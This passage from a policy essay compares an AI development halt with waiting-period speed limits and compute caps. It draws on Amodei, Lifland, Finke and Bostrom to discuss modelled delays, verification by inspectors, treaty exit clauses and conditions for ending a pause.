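| 50% | 30% | 32% | Halt |

People can therefore agree about every side effect of a halt and still disagree about whether to halt. Amodei thinks the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", which would put him near the top of the table. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so someone with his view would start further down the table.

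The result also depends on how well the halt works. If the starting risk is 10% but researchers learn so little that it falls only to 9%, the total risk with a halt is 11%, so continuing is safer. A halt that keeps companies from training larger models but doesn't fund or organise safety research could easily have this result.

These figures cover a whole series of AI systems, and Vredenburgh may be right that politicians will judge one system at a time instead.

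### Whether slowing down would be enough

Steel's efficiency requirement favours a measure with fewer drawbacks if it would give the same protection. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit instead. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones for a set period, initially 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Companies could still sell the new model, so patients and businesses would lose much less than under a pause.

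Lifland's group has modelled how much time such measures would gain. For its median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, the group generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
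| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days, according to the same model.

Amodei believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but on Lifland's figures his initial waiting period would gain less than half a year. It would cost less than a halt, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen it substantially, which might close the gap. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. That would also cost less than a complete halt, because companies could use the rest of their computing power to serve customers.

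Whether either measure is adequate depends on how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, a strict speed limit is preferable to a halt. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down in one country would not be enough. That would call for an international agreement, though not necessarily a complete halt. A joint cap on research that both countries could verify might provide the same time with fewer drawbacks.

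### Features that help a pause to pass

Verification matters most for an international halt. Without it, honest countries stop while cheats continue, which makes the danger from rivals worse. Inspectors can check whether the largest data centres are idle, and Bostrom suggests the United States and China could agree to this for a limited period. For companies, Amodei proposes independent evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee, like the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. A stronger method would let each country withhold a digital key that the others need to run their AI computers. Finke assumes this method won't be available, in which case countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

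Finke notes that better algorithms and training data would continue to improve AI under a cap on computing power. Data-centre inspectors could not prevent this. If these improvements and faster chips together tripled the power of the best possible training run each year, lifting the cap all at once after five years would allow a 243-fold jump. Companies might also prepare for the date in advance. Raising the cap in steps, with tests after each one, would let researchers find new dangers before the next increase. Finke also envisages relaxing the cap gradually.

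Conditions for ending the halt are harder to write. Finke grades them by how accurately they track the danger, how easily countries can verify them and how much freedom they leave each country. A fixed end date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safer. A requirement that no serious AI incidents occur is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage one. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts do not yet agree on how much progress is enough.

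Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to work out the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the halt for two years or end it. This gives researchers a deadline, which the October 2025 statement lacks. The sponsors' summary of the Sanders and Casar bill gives no deadline for the new agency's rules either. Without one, a slow start at the agency would prolong the pause even if AI had become safer.

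Under Finke's plan, a country could leave after giving four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so members could respond before an outsider overtook them. The clause reduces the danger from rivals but makes it easier for a member to abandon the halt. Finke would drop the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

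The treaty also has to specify what happens if countries still disagree when the halt is due to end. If the halt then ends automatically, the precaution lapses because of scientific uncertainty, which Steel's meta-precautionary principle is meant to prevent. If it continues automatically, a temporary measure can become permanent. Bostrom warns that officials might postpone a launch each time the date arrived, especially if they were young and healthy enough to wait. A compromise would be to raise the cap by one small step at each deadline unless inspectors or safety tests had found a specified danger. Development would resume slowly, and a country that wanted to stop it would need evidence that the others could check.
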